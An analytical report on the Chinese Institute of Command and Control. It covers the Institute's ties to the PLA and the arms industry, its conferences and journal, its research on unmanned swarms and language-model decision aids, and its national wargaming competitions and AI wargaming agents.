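# The Chinese Institute of Command and Control and research on intelligent warfare

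## What the Institute is and how it is tied to defence

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC, 中国指挥与控制学会) is a national professional society for people who study how armed forces and other large organisations gather information, make decisions and direct their members. It publishes a journal, holds an annual conference, and runs forums on unmanned systems and on swarms, which are groups of unmanned vehicles that coordinate largely among themselves. It also runs wargaming competitions, in which people or computer programs fight a simulated conflict under fixed rules. University engineers, professors from military academies and senior staff of arms companies have spoken at its events.

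The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, discloses little about the systems it uses to command troops, but much of the Institute's output is public. Analysts outside China therefore read it for clues to how Chinese officers think about artificial intelligence (AI). How useful these clues are depends partly on what sort of body the Institute is. Output from a PLA organ could reveal more than output from a learned society with military members, which can show what some specialists are working on.

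### Command and control

Command and control is the work of gathering information, deciding, giving orders and supervising how people carry them out. The Institute gave a longer definition with the same steps in its 2016 review of the discipline, which Zhang (2016) reported for the China News Service in *中国首部《指挥与控制学科发展报告》发布 周献中教授介绍报告内容*. Under that definition, the field applies automation, information technology and AI to collecting and processing intelligence, reaching a decision, drafting and sending orders, and monitoring their execution throughout. The purpose is to coordinate and direct "collective social activities", which could include civilian work such as running a bus network as well as fighting a battle.

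Artillery is a simple military example of command and control. An observer reports a target, someone works out the range and bearing and chooses which guns should fire, the crews receive an order, and the commander then receives a report of where the shells fell. In 1991 Chinese gunners still did the middle steps by hand, with slide rules and calculators, according to an admiring profile of the command systems specialist Liu Zhong in Zhejiang Online (2016). Liu was then at an artillery academy, watching the United States fight the Gulf War with a system that joined command, control, communications and intelligence. Liu moved into the field, became a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and worked on a command system that took five years to develop and had just entered service when the profile appeared.

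Flood response is a civilian example of command and control. Gauges and weather stations supply the information, officials decide whom to warn or move, the warning goes out, and later reports show whether people have left. Southern China was flooding when the Institute presented its review, and reporters asked about the floods. Experts who had helped to write the review divided emergency command into risk assessment and prevention, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and general support. China already had a national emergency warning system, which had been running since 2012. The China Meteorological Administration had led the work to build it.

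The Institute's phrase for this breadth is 军民共用, "shared by military and civilian users". As Zhang reported, the review's list of uses outside combat included firefighting, air traffic control, production scheduling and public administration. The phrase seems a fair description of the subject, but outside readers may not be able to tell from a paper's title whom the work is for. For example, a method of assigning rescue helicopters to villages could also help to assign drones to targets.

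### Intelligentized warfare and military-civil fusion

Chinese military writers describe modern war as passing through a sequence of forms. Mechanized warfare relies on engines, armour, aircraft and firepower. Informatized warfare adds sensors and digital networks that let scattered units share information and strike precisely. In intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), AI and autonomous systems take over part of the sensing, deciding and fighting. The stages overlap in practice. China's 2019 defence white paper still described intelligentized war as emerging, when the PLA had not finished mechanizing. By late 2020, official policy was to pursue all three together.

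In his report to the Communist Party's 2017 congress, Xi Jinping, who leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA, called for faster development of military intelligentization. Command and control is central to that programme. *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* (2026), published in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, argues that battlefields in an age of AI become so complicated, and the contest between opponents so intense, that command and control has to become intelligentized as well. The Institute was founded five years before Xi's call and so was not a response to it, but the call made the Institute's subject a stated priority of the leadership.

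Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and talent. It is meant to work in both directions, so that an arms maker can use a university's work on networks and a military technology can be sold to civilian buyers. The government's 2017 plan for AI made this two-way exchange one of its basic principles.

Scientific societies also have a part in the policy of military-civil fusion. The China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies and the Institute's parent, proposed a consortium of societies to support it, led by the China Ordnance Society and with defence science societies as founders. According to its charter, *中国科协军民融合学会联合体组织章程*, the consortium is needed because fusion is a national strategy that affects the military's fighting power as well as the economy, and no society can serve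 all of it alone. The charter's opening article does not list the founders by name, so it is evidence of what the Association wants from such societies but does not establish whether the Institute joined.

In July 2017 the Institute held the third China Military and Civilian Integration Expo, a three-day event with seminars. One speaker was Yang Wei, deputy director of the science and technology commission at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft maker. *China expected to overtake West in future air operations with big data* (People's Daily Online, 2017) reports that Yang expected air superiority to depend more on "information agility" and less on fighter jets and pilots, and thought that big data and AI gave China an opening to overtake the West. The Institute helped military-civil fusion by giving a senior figure in the arms industry a platform, but this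 does not show whether AVIC has any say in how the Institute runs.

### Legal status and size

The Institute is legally a civilian body. It was founded on 16 September 2012 and is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which is responsible for China's non-profit organisations. It operates under the "direct leadership" of the China Association for Science and Technology. These details come from the Institute's description of itself, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces with the proceedings of the 2025 conference. The Institute also claims there to be the only national-level academic society in its field.

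The Institute's civilian registration establishes that it is outside the PLA's chain of command, but not that it is independent of the state. The Communist Party has authority over all Chinese social organisations and over the PLA, so a civilian society and a military academy ultimately answer to the same leadership.

The Institute may also nominate candidates for membership of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Membership is among the highest honours open to a Chinese scientist, so the power to nominate gives researchers in a fairly narrow field, including those whose best work is secret, a reason to care about their standing in the Institute. In 2018 the Ministry of Civil Affairs rated the Institute 4A, one grade below the top, in its assessment of national social organisations.

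By 23 September 2025 the Institute had 14,000 individual members, 229 institutional members, a council of 146 members and 57 branches. Of the branches, 47 were technical committees, each of which brings together specialists in one part of the field, such as network science or swarm control. The other 10 were working committees, which handle work that cuts across specialities. One is for younger researchers and another is for scientific and technological innovation.

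Most of a technical committee's work is ordinary academic business. In 2017 the committee on the security and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that radio and radar share, helped to run a conference in Harbin on predicting and controlling the electromagnetic environment. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control invited papers for the conference, which was to have a day of invited lectures followed by a day of papers in parallel groups. Organisers were to recommend the papers to journals, including the Institute's own *Journal of Command and Control* and several titles on electronic warfare.

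### Ties to defence

The Institute clearly has links with the military and the arms industry, but they vary in strength. A person's employment, a speech at a forum and control of a committee each support a different conclusion.

In 2016 the Institute's president was Dai Hao, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who chaired the forum that accompanied the review. Zhang gave Dai's academy title and office but no military rank or employer, so that account does not establish that an officer ran the Institute. The Institute's 2025 description gives the number of council members as 146 but does not name the president or give anyone's employer. Showing that the PLA controls the Institute through its council would require the members' names and careers.

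The speakers at Dai's forum are better evidence. The forum's theme was intelligent drone combat technology. Huang Changqiang of the Air Force Engineering University spoke on getting from "AlphaGo", the program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go that spring, to "AlphaEagle", a label for autonomous combat aircraft. Liu Zhong and Qiu Xiaogang, colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, also spoke. Both universities belong to the PLA. So at least one person whose command system the PLA had recently put into service was presenting research at an Institute forum. Being invited to speak gave no one an official position, and none of the talks committed the PLA to anything.

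Civilians in the Institute can have military ties of their own. Li Xu, a professor who heads a communications laboratory, sits on the Institute's working committee for scientific and technological innovation. In 2014 Li led the development of a broadband radio that forms its own network, with each set relaying traffic for the others. According to Li's profile page at Beijing Jiaotong University, *李旭*, the equipment has gone into service in quantity. The page uses 列装, a term for issuing equipment to troops. The laboratory supports product development at several aerospace and arms groups, and its research funding from all sources came to nearly 100 million yuan over five years. All of this runs through the university, so the radio is not the Institute's work, but Li's committee seat shows that a supplier of military equipment takes part in the Institute's affairs.

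Other members look much more like ordinary academics. An associate professor at Beihang University joined the youth committee in April 2022, the network science committee that May and the swarm committee in December. An academic at Xi'an Jiaotong University, who is deputy director-general of the youth committee and sits on the swarm committee, lists editorial roles at journals of the IEEE, the international engineers' association based in the United States. Beihang is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that openly do military research, so its staff are more likely to have some connection to defence. Even so, a seat on the swarm committee is weak evidence that someone works on weapons.

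Institutional members are harder to judge because the Institute gives their number, 229, in its general description but does not list them. Some may well be arms manufacturers or military institutes, but membership alone would show only that they take part in the Institute, not that they control it.

The Harbin conference comes closest to an institutional tie, because defence organisations supplied staff and facilities for Institute business. The spectrum committee organised it jointly with a state key laboratory that studies how complex electromagnetic environments affect electronic systems. Harbin Engineering University, another of the Seven Sons, helped to host it, as did a laboratory of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. Chinese societies commonly attach a committee to a host institution that provides its secretariat. One of these laboratories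 might have had that role, but the notice lists the organisers of only one meeting, which is not enough to tell.

It also required authors to keep state and military secrets out of their submissions and to attach proof that their employer had carried out a secrecy review. The organisers evidently expected some contributors to have access to secrets. Readers outside would therefore see only what the contributors' employers had agreed to release.

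Nothing in this record shows that the Institute has authority to set PLA doctrine, the official principles on how the force fights. The PLA's leading institution for doctrine is the Academy of Military Sciences, which reports directly to the Central Military Commission. The Institute's ideas could still reach doctrine, since an officer who hears a paper at one of its forums may later help to draft it. To show that this had happened, an analyst would have to find the idea in the PLA's own documents.

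### The 2016 review of the discipline

The definition of command and control given earlier comes from a review that China Science and Technology Press published in April 2016 as the country's first report on the discipline. The review covers 2014 and 2015, and the Institute presented it in Beijing on 6 July. Command and control became a recognised academic subject in China only in 2009, although the Institute dates the field to the 1970s.

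For the review, the Institute used China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese academic writing, to see which subjects researchers covered between 2010 and 2015. Jiang (2016) reported in *China issues first report on command and control*, for People's Daily Online, that simulation and modelling ranked first and that most of the modelling was military. Cyberspace was not among the top ten subjects. Postgraduate students favoured information fusion (combining reports from several sensors into one picture), drones, and genetic algorithms, which search for a good solution by repeatedly mixing and altering candidate answers.

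The count covers only published work, and Zhou Xianzhong, the Nanjing University professor who was deputy head of the drafting group, told reporters that many of the field's most advanced technologies "come from the military and are therefore classified". Cyberspace may rank low because few people were studying it, because those who were could not publish, or because they published under another discipline. The period also ends before Xi's 2017 call, so the ranking is at best a baseline and a poor guide to what researchers work on now.

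Many of the field's researchers came from military academies and institutes with a military background. Zhou thought institutions had cooperated well but needed to work together more closely. Zhou also thought China lacked new theory compared with other countries, and Jiang quoted Zhou as saying that many of its existing theories "have not yet been put into practice on actual programs". The review found similar weaknesses in disaster warning, where China was close to the international leaders in some techniques for monitoring a single hazard but had barely begun on systems that combine several.

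## The conference, the journal and the forums on unmanned systems and swarms

### The annual conference and its trade fair

The Institute's main yearly meeting is the China Command and Control Conference. The 13th took place in Beijing from 15 to 17 May 2025, and Springer published the papers in English as *Proceedings of 2025 13th China Conference on Command and Control* (2026). The Institute edited the volume.

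For one of its smaller meetings, the 2017 Harbin conference on the electromagnetic environment, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control asked for only unpublished work. Papers were due on 15 July, and the meeting began on 23 August. Employers reviewed the papers for secrecy before the organisers saw them. The main conference may have somewhat different rules. Springer describes that conference's 2025 papers as "original, peer-reviewed" but does not give the number of reviewers or the rejection rate, so it is hard to know how demanding the review was.

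The 2025 book has 748 pages. The paper on land forces discussed below is the 33rd and starts on page 397, which suggests the book contains about 60 papers. The 12th conference, in May 2024, produced *Proceedings of 2024 12th China Conference on Command and Control Volume I* (2024), with 491 pages, and *Volume II* (2024), with 463.

Springer lists 32 topics for 2025. Some are plainly military, such as special operations against terrorists, data links and the management of "smart barracks". Others are civilian, including air traffic control, supply chains and city government. AI comes up under several headings, including "GPT Technology", game theory, unmanned systems and "Cluster Intelligence", the translators' term for swarms. Cyberspace, which was not among the top ten subjects in the Institute's count for 2010 to 2015, now has two headings. This is weak evidence of a change in research,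 because a topic list reflects what the organisers would accept, not what people submitted. The organisers also seem to reuse the list, since the 2024 version opens with the same headings in the same order.

The papers vary widely. Several from 2025 would fit into any engineering conference. One reviews ways of interpreting radar images when few of them have labels, and another deals with building software out of small independent services. *Intelligent Command and Control and Its Envisioned Future Typical Modes*, from the 11th conference in 2023, is at the other extreme. It sets out five features of intelligent command, including a resilient system that adapts to events, cooperation between people and machines across land, sea and air, and "deep cognitive understanding through big data". These features are aspirations, and it would be hard to test whether a system had them.

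A trade fair for military technology accompanies the conference. cntoolbox's *10th China (Beijing) Military Intelligent Technology Equipment Expo*, an advance listing for the 2025 fair, advertised radios, simulators, armoured vehicles, radar, drones, unmanned boats and complete command systems. Its figures of 2,300 exhibitors and 240,000 visitors are totals for the nine earlier fairs, which began in 2015, and average about 260 exhibitors and 27,000 visitors per fair. In this advertisement, the organisers forecast 60,000 visitors for 2025, more than twice the average. The Military and Civilian Integration Expo of 2017 appears to have been the same fair under an older name, since it was numbered third, which fits a series that began in 2015.

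The Institute scheduled the 14th conference and the 11th fair for 14 to 16 May 2026, at the same convention centre. cntoolbox's *14th China Command and Control Conference* gives only advance figures, which are inconsistent. It lists over 500 exhibitors in one place and more than 1,200 companies in another, and gives attendance as either upwards of 10,000 or "tens of thousands". The expected exhibitors included the Second and Third Academies of the state missile maker CASIC, the chip designer Loongson and Huaru Technology, which makes military simulation software. This advance information does not establish whether the event took place or how large it was.

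### A paper on unmanned land forces

In *Preliminary Analysis of the Structure of Land Unmanned Combat Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional land forces have suffered heavy losses in the war in Ukraine and have struggled to seize territory. They expect future armies to move towards unmanned systems organised on the principles of "mosaic warfare". The Beijing Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons of National Defence, lists the paper in its research catalogue.

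Mosaic warfare is an idea from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the military. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) explain the reasoning in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study DARPA sponsored. A destroyer or an army brigade carries its own sensors, commanders and weapons, which makes it powerful but also expensive, scarce and fairly easy to find. The alternative is to spread those functions over many smaller, cheaper units and combine those units differently for each task. For example, a frigate and several unmanned vessels could replace a group of three destroyers. On land, ground robots and drones could help small units with scouting, supply and self-defence.

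A commander could not keep track of so many units by hand, so Clark and colleagues divide the work between "human command" and "machine control". The commander sets the tasks and enters an estimate of the enemy's strength. A control program identifies which units are in communication, and the commander chooses which of these to make available. The program then requests bids for the tasks from the units. A bid's quality depends on factors such as the unit's distance from the target, speed and condition. The program uses the bids to put together a plan, which the commander reviews.

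Yu and colleagues apply to land combat the general principles of dividing functions among units, dispersing the units and keeping costs down. One small vehicle might look for targets, a second relay messages and a third carry a gun. An enemy who destroyed the first would remove only a sensor, whereas destroying a tank would remove the sensor, the gun and the crew together.

The paper uses "systematic structural design" to propose a force, and its stated aim is to provide a reference for those developing future land systems. The abstract reports no simulation or field test, so it gives no reason to think that the proposed force would survive the conditions that destroyed so many vehicles in Ukraine. A force of cheap robots also has problems of its own, since each robot needs power, maintenance and a radio link, and someone still has to hold the ground afterwards.

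In the American study, Clark and colleagues ran three wargames that set mosaic forces against traditional ones, and found evidence for many of the benefits they had expected. But they had to make assumptions about communications, logistics and AI, and their control program was much simpler than a real one would be. They also noticed that players tended to accept the program's plans "without significant question or analysis". This seems to deserve more attention than it gets, because the scheme relies on a human commander to catch the machine's mistakes.

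Other Chinese authors approach mosaic warfare as a threat. In *Analysis of Combat Concept of "Mosaic Warfare" and Countermeasures*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy and in a PLA unit, consider how the American concept could affect the protection of Chinese targets, control of the electromagnetic spectrum and the suddenness of an attack. They then discuss countermeasures. An army can prepare to counter an idea while also borrowing from it, so Chinese papers may use the term "mosaic warfare" in either context. Work outside China also connects the concept with Ukraine. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* uses the war to challenge the assumption that the concept belongs to the distant future.

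In September 2025 the PLA paraded a formation of unmanned land equipment through Beijing. According to CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025), the machines can carry out reconnaissance, assault and mine clearance, and support infantry squads. Operators can control them remotely, and the state broadcaster says they can also move independently and work in groups. The parade came less than four months after the conference, so the equipment must have been in development well before Yu and colleagues presented their design. The parade is good evidence that the vehicles exist, but not that they can cooperate under fire, which a mosaic force would need to do.

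### The journal and its work on large models

The Institute's *Journal of Command and Control* (指挥与控制学报) reached its ninth volume in 2023 and its tenth in 2024, so the first appears to date from 2015, three years after the Institute's founding. By 2018 it was publishing articles on intelligentized warfare. Readers can easily confuse it with *Command Control and Simulation*, a separate journal that covers many of the same subjects.

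Two of its recent articles concern the use of data and AI in command. In 2023 Zheng Shaoqiu and others defined military big data and described the obstacles to using it and the practical engineering work done so far. In 2024 Zhang Hongguang and others set out the principles and typical uses of decision aids that run on large models, the class of AI that includes chatbots. It makes sense that the work on data came first, because these aids are of little use to a headquarters whose records are spread across many incompatible systems.

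Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, cite both articles and work through the same problem in more detail. Their article appeared in another journal, *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, so it is not the Institute's work, but it is a good illustration of what such an aid would do. A "data middle platform" is a shared layer of software that collects data from separate systems and supplies it to any program that needs it. Qiu and colleagues add a language model to this layer and give it four jobs:

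- turning intelligence reports from many sources into event records with a uniform format
- extracting facts for a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them (which battalion belongs to which brigade, for instance)
- drafting several possible plans, using stored knowledge and past cases
- picking out target positions and troop deployments, so that other software can draw them on a map.

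The third job is the most ambitious. According to Qiu and colleagues, staff mostly write such plans by hand because no existing command model could handle loosely structured decisions. The researchers expect a language model to save labour and quickly produce several options in a standard format.

They are fairly frank about the drawbacks. The model may "hallucinate", or state something false as fact, a risk they list for both the event records and the plans. It may also fill the knowledge graph with duplicate or contradictory entries, and its plans may not be workable. Qiu and colleagues still see advantages in older methods of building knowledge graphs, which they rate as accurate, easy to interpret and cheap to run.

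These errors could build on one another. If the model misread a report and recorded a bridge where there is none, a plan could send a column across it, and the mapping software would draw the bridge with the same symbol as a real one. An officer who checked only the finished map would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Keeping the original report attached to each record would help, although someone would still need time to read it.

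Qiu and colleagues also include a sample answer from their model. Asked how many steps there usually are in reaching an operational decision, it listed five: analyse the enemy, judge the situation, draw up a plan, settle the decision and carry it out. This is a reasonable textbook answer, except that carrying out a decision is not a step in reaching it. Reciting a procedure is also much easier than following it when reports are late and conflicting. The journal received the manuscript in November 2024 and published it online in March 2026. Language models improved a great deal in between, so both the answer and the list of faults reflect an earlier generation of models.

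### The swarm forums

The Institute also runs smaller meetings for specialists. Its 7th Youth Forum on Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control took place in person and online on 24 March 2023. The hosts were the Institute's committee on the subject, two departments of Beihang University and the Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute, an AVIC fighter design house.

*7th Youth Forum on Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control Held* (Dong, 2023) lists speakers from six universities, including Tsinghua, Southeast University and Beihang itself. They spoke about how unmanned vehicles can navigate and determine their position in difficult surroundings, how to combine information from several sources, how to distribute decisions across a group, and how groups cooperate or compete. About 60 people attended in person and more than 4,000 watched the live broadcast on WeChat and Tencent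 Meeting. Because the talks were broadcast publicly, they are unlikely to have contained anything secret, so the forum is a better guide to what Chinese academics teach each other about swarms than to what the PLA can do with them.

The chairman, Dong Xiwang, was at the same time deputy dean of Beihang's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, deputy secretary general of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, and deputy chief engineer for AI at AVIC's Shenyang design institute. Dong's posts are a closer tie between AVIC and the Institute of Command and Control than Yang Wei's speech at the 2017 expo, though they do not establish that Dong acted there on AVIC's behalf.

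### How a swarm agrees, and what happens when it loses contact

Cooperative control, the forum's subject, means getting a group of vehicles to act together when none of them controls the others. A basic problem is getting the vehicles to agree on something, such as an altitude, a heading or a target's estimated position, when each can communicate only with those near it.

The textbook solution is the consensus rule. In every round, each vehicle compares its own value with those of its neighbours, adds up the differences and moves part of the way towards them:

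new value = old value + ε × (sum of each neighbour's value minus the old value)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step. If it is too large, the vehicles overshoot and the disagreement can grow.

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, are flying at 90, 120 and 180 metres, and ε is one third. A and C are too far apart to communicate, but both can exchange messages with B. In the first round, A is 30 metres below B and climbs by 10, while C is 60 metres above B and descends by 20. B's differences from its two neighbours leave a net 30 metres upwards, so it climbs by 10. In the second round, B's neighbours are 30 metres below and 30 metres above. These differences cancel out, so B stays where it is while A climbs by another 10 and C descends by 10.

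| Round | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 m | 120 m | 180 m | 90 m |
| 1 | 100 m | 130 m | 160 m | 60 m |
| 2 | 110 m | 130 m | 150 m | 40 m |

The gap shrinks by a third in each round, and the drones approach 130 metres, the average of their starting altitudes, even though no drone calculates that average and A and C never exchange messages.

Now suppose that jamming cuts the link between B and C after the first round. C has no neighbours left and stays at 160 metres, while A and B settle at 115. Each drone is still following the rule correctly, but the swarm has split into two groups that disagree by 45 metres. If the link comes back, the three resume their approach to 130 metres and the interruption has only delayed them. In general, the group can still agree when links come and go, as long as the working links keep connecting the whole group over time.

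If the link fails in only one direction, so that B still receives C's messages but C no longer receives B's, C stays at 160 metres and the other two gradually climb to its altitude. C becomes the leader by accident, which would be a problem if its altimeter were faulty and a worse one if an enemy were sending messages in its place.

Chinese researchers are working on problems close to this one. A paper at the 2025 conference dealt with identifying the key nodes in wireless networks. B is such a node in the example, because A and C have no connection without it. Another paper dealt with delayed signals in networks where some members pull together and others pull apart, and with how to make a network settle within a limited time. But neither topic is the same as a swarm flying through jamming, and Dong's account of the 2023 forum gives no figure for how many links a swarm could lose before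 it broke up.

Clark and colleagues assume that an enemy will often cut communications, so they propose that commanders direct only the units they can still reach. In the example, a commander in contact with drones A and B would plan for those two. Drone C would still be flying at 160 metres, and its designers would have to decide beforehand whether it should go home, wait for contact or carry on with its last orders.

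## Wargaming competitions and contests between people and AI

### The national competition

The Institute's National Wargaming Competition reaches far more people than its conference or forums. More than 30,000 people entered in 2026, over twice the individual membership the Institute reported the year before. Most of the competition takes place on computers, where players move units across a digital map and order them to attack.

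Wang's *Wargaming Design for Cyber Warfare* dates the competition to 2016, but the organisers give 2017. Their numbering supports the later date, since an annual competition that held its ninth final in December 2025 would have started in 2017.

The Beijing Institute of Technology hosted the Beijing and Tianjin round of the 2023 national wargaming competition. Under the university's notice, *关于组织2023年第七届全国兵棋推演大赛“北理杯”京津分赛区比赛通知* (2023), entrants had to come from mainland China and hold no other nationality. They could be researchers, company employees, or students at civilian universities or military academies. Teams of up to three played online in July and August and met in person for a regional final in September. The organisers recommended the best teams for the national competition.

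The organisers describe the competition as a public-benefit event for defence education, and the National Defence Education Office supports it. The 2023 notice also lists more practical aims, which are to speed up the use of AI in military command and control and to select a new generation of people for defence work. The notice offers winners trophies and certificates but does not describe a route from the competition into a military job.

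Provinces also hold contests. In October 2026 the PLA's Army Infantry Academy ran one in Jiangxi for the provincial propaganda and education departments. *江西省第三届“八一杯”兵棋推演大赛举行 36所院校2542名选手报名参加* (Li, 2026) reports that it drew 2,542 entrants from 36 institutions. One track used the same platform as the national competition, and the other simulated soldiers and unmanned systems fighting through a city. An aviation vocational college won both tracks. Wargaming also became part of a national defence contest for young people that year, which put it on the Ministry of Education's list of approved competitions.

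The ninth national final took place in Suzhou from 2 to 5 December 2025. Wang counts five events that year in the text, but the accompanying table has six. The difference may be the contest with physical boards, which the organisers had just added.

| Event in 2025 | Level | Platform | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People against people | Strategic, all services | Mozi Future Commander | None listed |
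| People and systems together | Campaign, all services | Lingyi | Shares decisions with the players |
| Air combat algorithms | Single actions, air force | Zhikong | Directs unmanned systems |
| Urban operations algorithms | Single actions, army | Chengchi Gonglue | Helps with decisions and plays against opponents |
| Long-range strike | Campaign, navy | Juesheng Qianli | Large models interpret the situation and respond to it |
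| Board wargames | Educational, army | "Red Classics" board games | None listed |

The tenth final opened in Changsha on 2 December 2026. The Xiaoxiang Morning Herald's *博弈在没有硝烟的战场！第十届全国兵棋推演大赛长沙开赛* (2026) names the China Society of Military Science as joint host. Teams of two played the main event. One pair, both veterans, was the first militia team to reach a national final. Most of the other players interviewed were students interested in military affairs. One said the competition partly made up for not getting into a military academy.

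The main event has also changed platform, and all its players now use a new version of Lingyi, which includes AI assistants they can consult. As a result, even the contest between people no longer depends on human judgement alone. The organisers will announce the winners after all the events have finished.

Wang credits the competitions with having "significantly supported Chinese military development", including the creation of the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Information Support Force, but offers no evidence. A contest played largely by students probably had little to do with reorganising the armed forces.

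### The 2024 final

The 2024 final was set on the border between Europe and Russia on 4 October 2028. In Wang's summary of the scenario, a buffer state has tilted towards "R-State", and an Atlantic-led alliance strikes first to keep it away from Europe. Each side had a commander and two other players, who carried out the commander's orders and managed the forces. A control team acted as referee.

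Each side received a briefing from its imaginary headquarters with the background, the enemy's situation, and its own tasks and their timing. It also received a list of equipment with a points value for each item. The two sides' totals differed by no more than 1.5%. The scenario covered two and a half hours. Each side gained points by destroying important targets and lost points when its own were destroyed, but human casualties did not affect the score. The side with the higher score at the end won.

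Suppose, for example, that a radar station is worth 100 points and an aircraft 20, and that when either is destroyed, its owner loses that many points and the other side gains them. Red sends six aircraft against Blue's radar station, destroys it and loses four of them. Red gains 100 points and loses 80, so it finishes on +20 and Blue on −20, whether the four crews ejected safely or died.

The time limit also affects tactics. With five minutes left, a team that was slightly behind would have good reason to risk its last two aircraft attacking any target worth more than they were, even though a real commander might need those aircraft the next morning.

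This scoring rewards choosing valuable targets, striking at the right moment and keeping losses low, and it makes three people work together under pressure, all of which are parts of command. But Wang lists no points for holding ground, protecting civilians or keeping ammunition in reserve. R-State also looks a lot like Russia, which has nuclear weapons, but the score doesn't reflect the risk that a first strike might lead to nuclear war.

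Balanced forces make it easier to attribute a win to the players. They also remove a decision that real commanders often face, whether to fight at all when the other side is stronger. Equal points may not give equal chances, since a few long-range missiles could be more useful in practice than tanks worth the same number of points. To correct for this, each pair of teams in the 2023 regional round played twice and swapped sides.

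### Prophet 1.0 and later agents

A wargaming agent is a program that reads the state of the game and chooses its own moves. In September 2017 the Institute co-sponsored a forum on AI and wargaming at the PLA's National Defense University. Prophet 1.0, an agent from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat human teams there by seven games to one. That December it beat leading teams by three to one. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, reported both results in China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019).

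These are small samples. If each game had been a coin toss, Prophet would have won at least seven out of eight about 3.5% of the time, and at least three out of four about 31% of the time. The September result is therefore fairly good evidence that Prophet was better than the teams it met, while the December result means little by itself. Both contests appear to have involved fairly simple land battles.

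In April 2018 a rocket maker, the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, held a similar contest on a platform called Juesheng Qianli. Its agent, Xiao Yi, beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two. The long-range strike event of 2025 used a platform of the same name, which may well be a later version. From September to December 2018, universities, research institutes and technology companies entered agents in an open competition, where the agents played against people and each other.

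The 2023 regional round also had an event for agents. Entrants had to write their own programs and submit design documents. They had up to ten minutes between games to change the code or its settings, so an agent's record could partly reflect its programmers' fixes for weaknesses exposed in earlier games.

Many of these agents learned little or nothing. *兵棋推演的智能决策技术与挑战* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a review by researchers at the Institute of Automation, describes most competition agents as "knowledge-driven", meaning that programmers write the tactics of good players as rules. One rule might make a tank fire if an enemy is in range and otherwise move to the nearest cover. The method needs few resources and is easy to understand, but the agent is limited by the knowledge of the people behind its rules and copes badly with situations they did not foresee. Zidong Zhijian 2.0, from the same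 laboratory, is of this type, although its designers gave it general descriptions of terrain and forces so that it could adapt quickly to new scenarios.

Other agents use reinforcement learning, in which they play many games, often against earlier versions of themselves, and adjust their choices towards those that earned a reward. The laboratory's AlphaWar combined this with learning from examples. In 2020 it passed what Yin and colleagues call a Turing test against professional-level players, which presumably means its opponents could not tell it from a person. This is evidence that AlphaWar played like a human, but not necessarily that it played better than one.

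Wargames pose problems for reinforcement learning that Go does not. Go players see the whole board and the rules involve no chance, but in the wargames that Yin and colleagues describe, players see only part of the enemy's force, dice affect the result of every attack, and lost units never come back. The sides may also be unequal, with better reconnaissance for Red and more tanks for Blue. An agent that makes a sensible attack and loses a tank to an unlucky roll may learn to avoid such attacks, and it will need many more games to correct the mistake.

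Researchers had mostly tested such methods on much smaller problems. One experiment in the review had just two tanks on each side. Yin and colleagues thought that some agents had reached a professional standard in particular scenarios, but that the field was still some way from building agents that could beat people at wargames in general. They submitted the review in 2021, before the recent progress in AI.

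More recent contests put people and AI on the same side. A team from Beijing University of Chemical Technology won the human-machine event in Suzhou in 2025, its second title in three years. According to the university's *Students from the College of Information Science and Technology won the National* (2025), the team played with the help of "knowledge-enhanced large models". The university does not explain how the players and the models divided the work, so the win is hard to compare with Prophet's.

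### The standard for intelligent wargame systems

An agent written for one wargame will not normally run on another, because each program represents units and orders differently. To address this, the Institute issued T/CICC 31006-2025, *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*, on 27 November 2025. It is a group standard, a voluntary technical standard that a Chinese association issues on its own authority.

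The Institute of Automation proposed the standard and led the drafting. Two of the drafters, Ni Wancheng and Huang Kaiqi, also worked on the 2023 review of agents. The other participants were Nankai University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, a research institute of the state defence electronics group CETC, a network equipment company, and the test and training base of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The base is a military unit, and helping to write a standard that the Chinese Institute of Command and Control published is a closer tie than giving a speech at a forum.

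The standard divides a system into three layers:

- The application layer holds the programs that people and agents use, including screens for players, referees and spectators.
- The business logic layer runs the game. It contains the rules and the "room" in which a match takes place, and it manages users and their permissions.
- The data layer carries information between the other two and stores a record of each game for later study.

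The main part of the data layer is the "decision bus", a shared channel to which every player, agent and simulation connects. It has a message bus for live traffic, such as orders, and a data bus for stored material, such as past games for training agents. Because everything connects to the bus in the same way, an organiser could replace one agent with another, or with a person, without rebuilding the game.

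One full turn goes as follows:

1. The room sends each side the current situation, limited to what that side is allowed to see. Red's agent might learn that its tank is on a hill and that a Blue vehicle is on the road below.
2. The agent's decision function takes in this situation and returns a list of actions. Each action names a unit, a type of action and a target, for example "tank 3, attack, Blue vehicle".
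3. The agent's software sends the list to the room, which also collects Blue's actions.
4. The simulation checks which actions the rules allow and works out their results. This is adjudication, the step in which the system decides whether the shot hit.
5. The simulation produces a new situation, in which the Blue vehicle may be a wreck, and the room sends it out to start the next turn.

For training, the same cycle runs inside a single program without graphics or network traffic, so an agent can play many games quickly.

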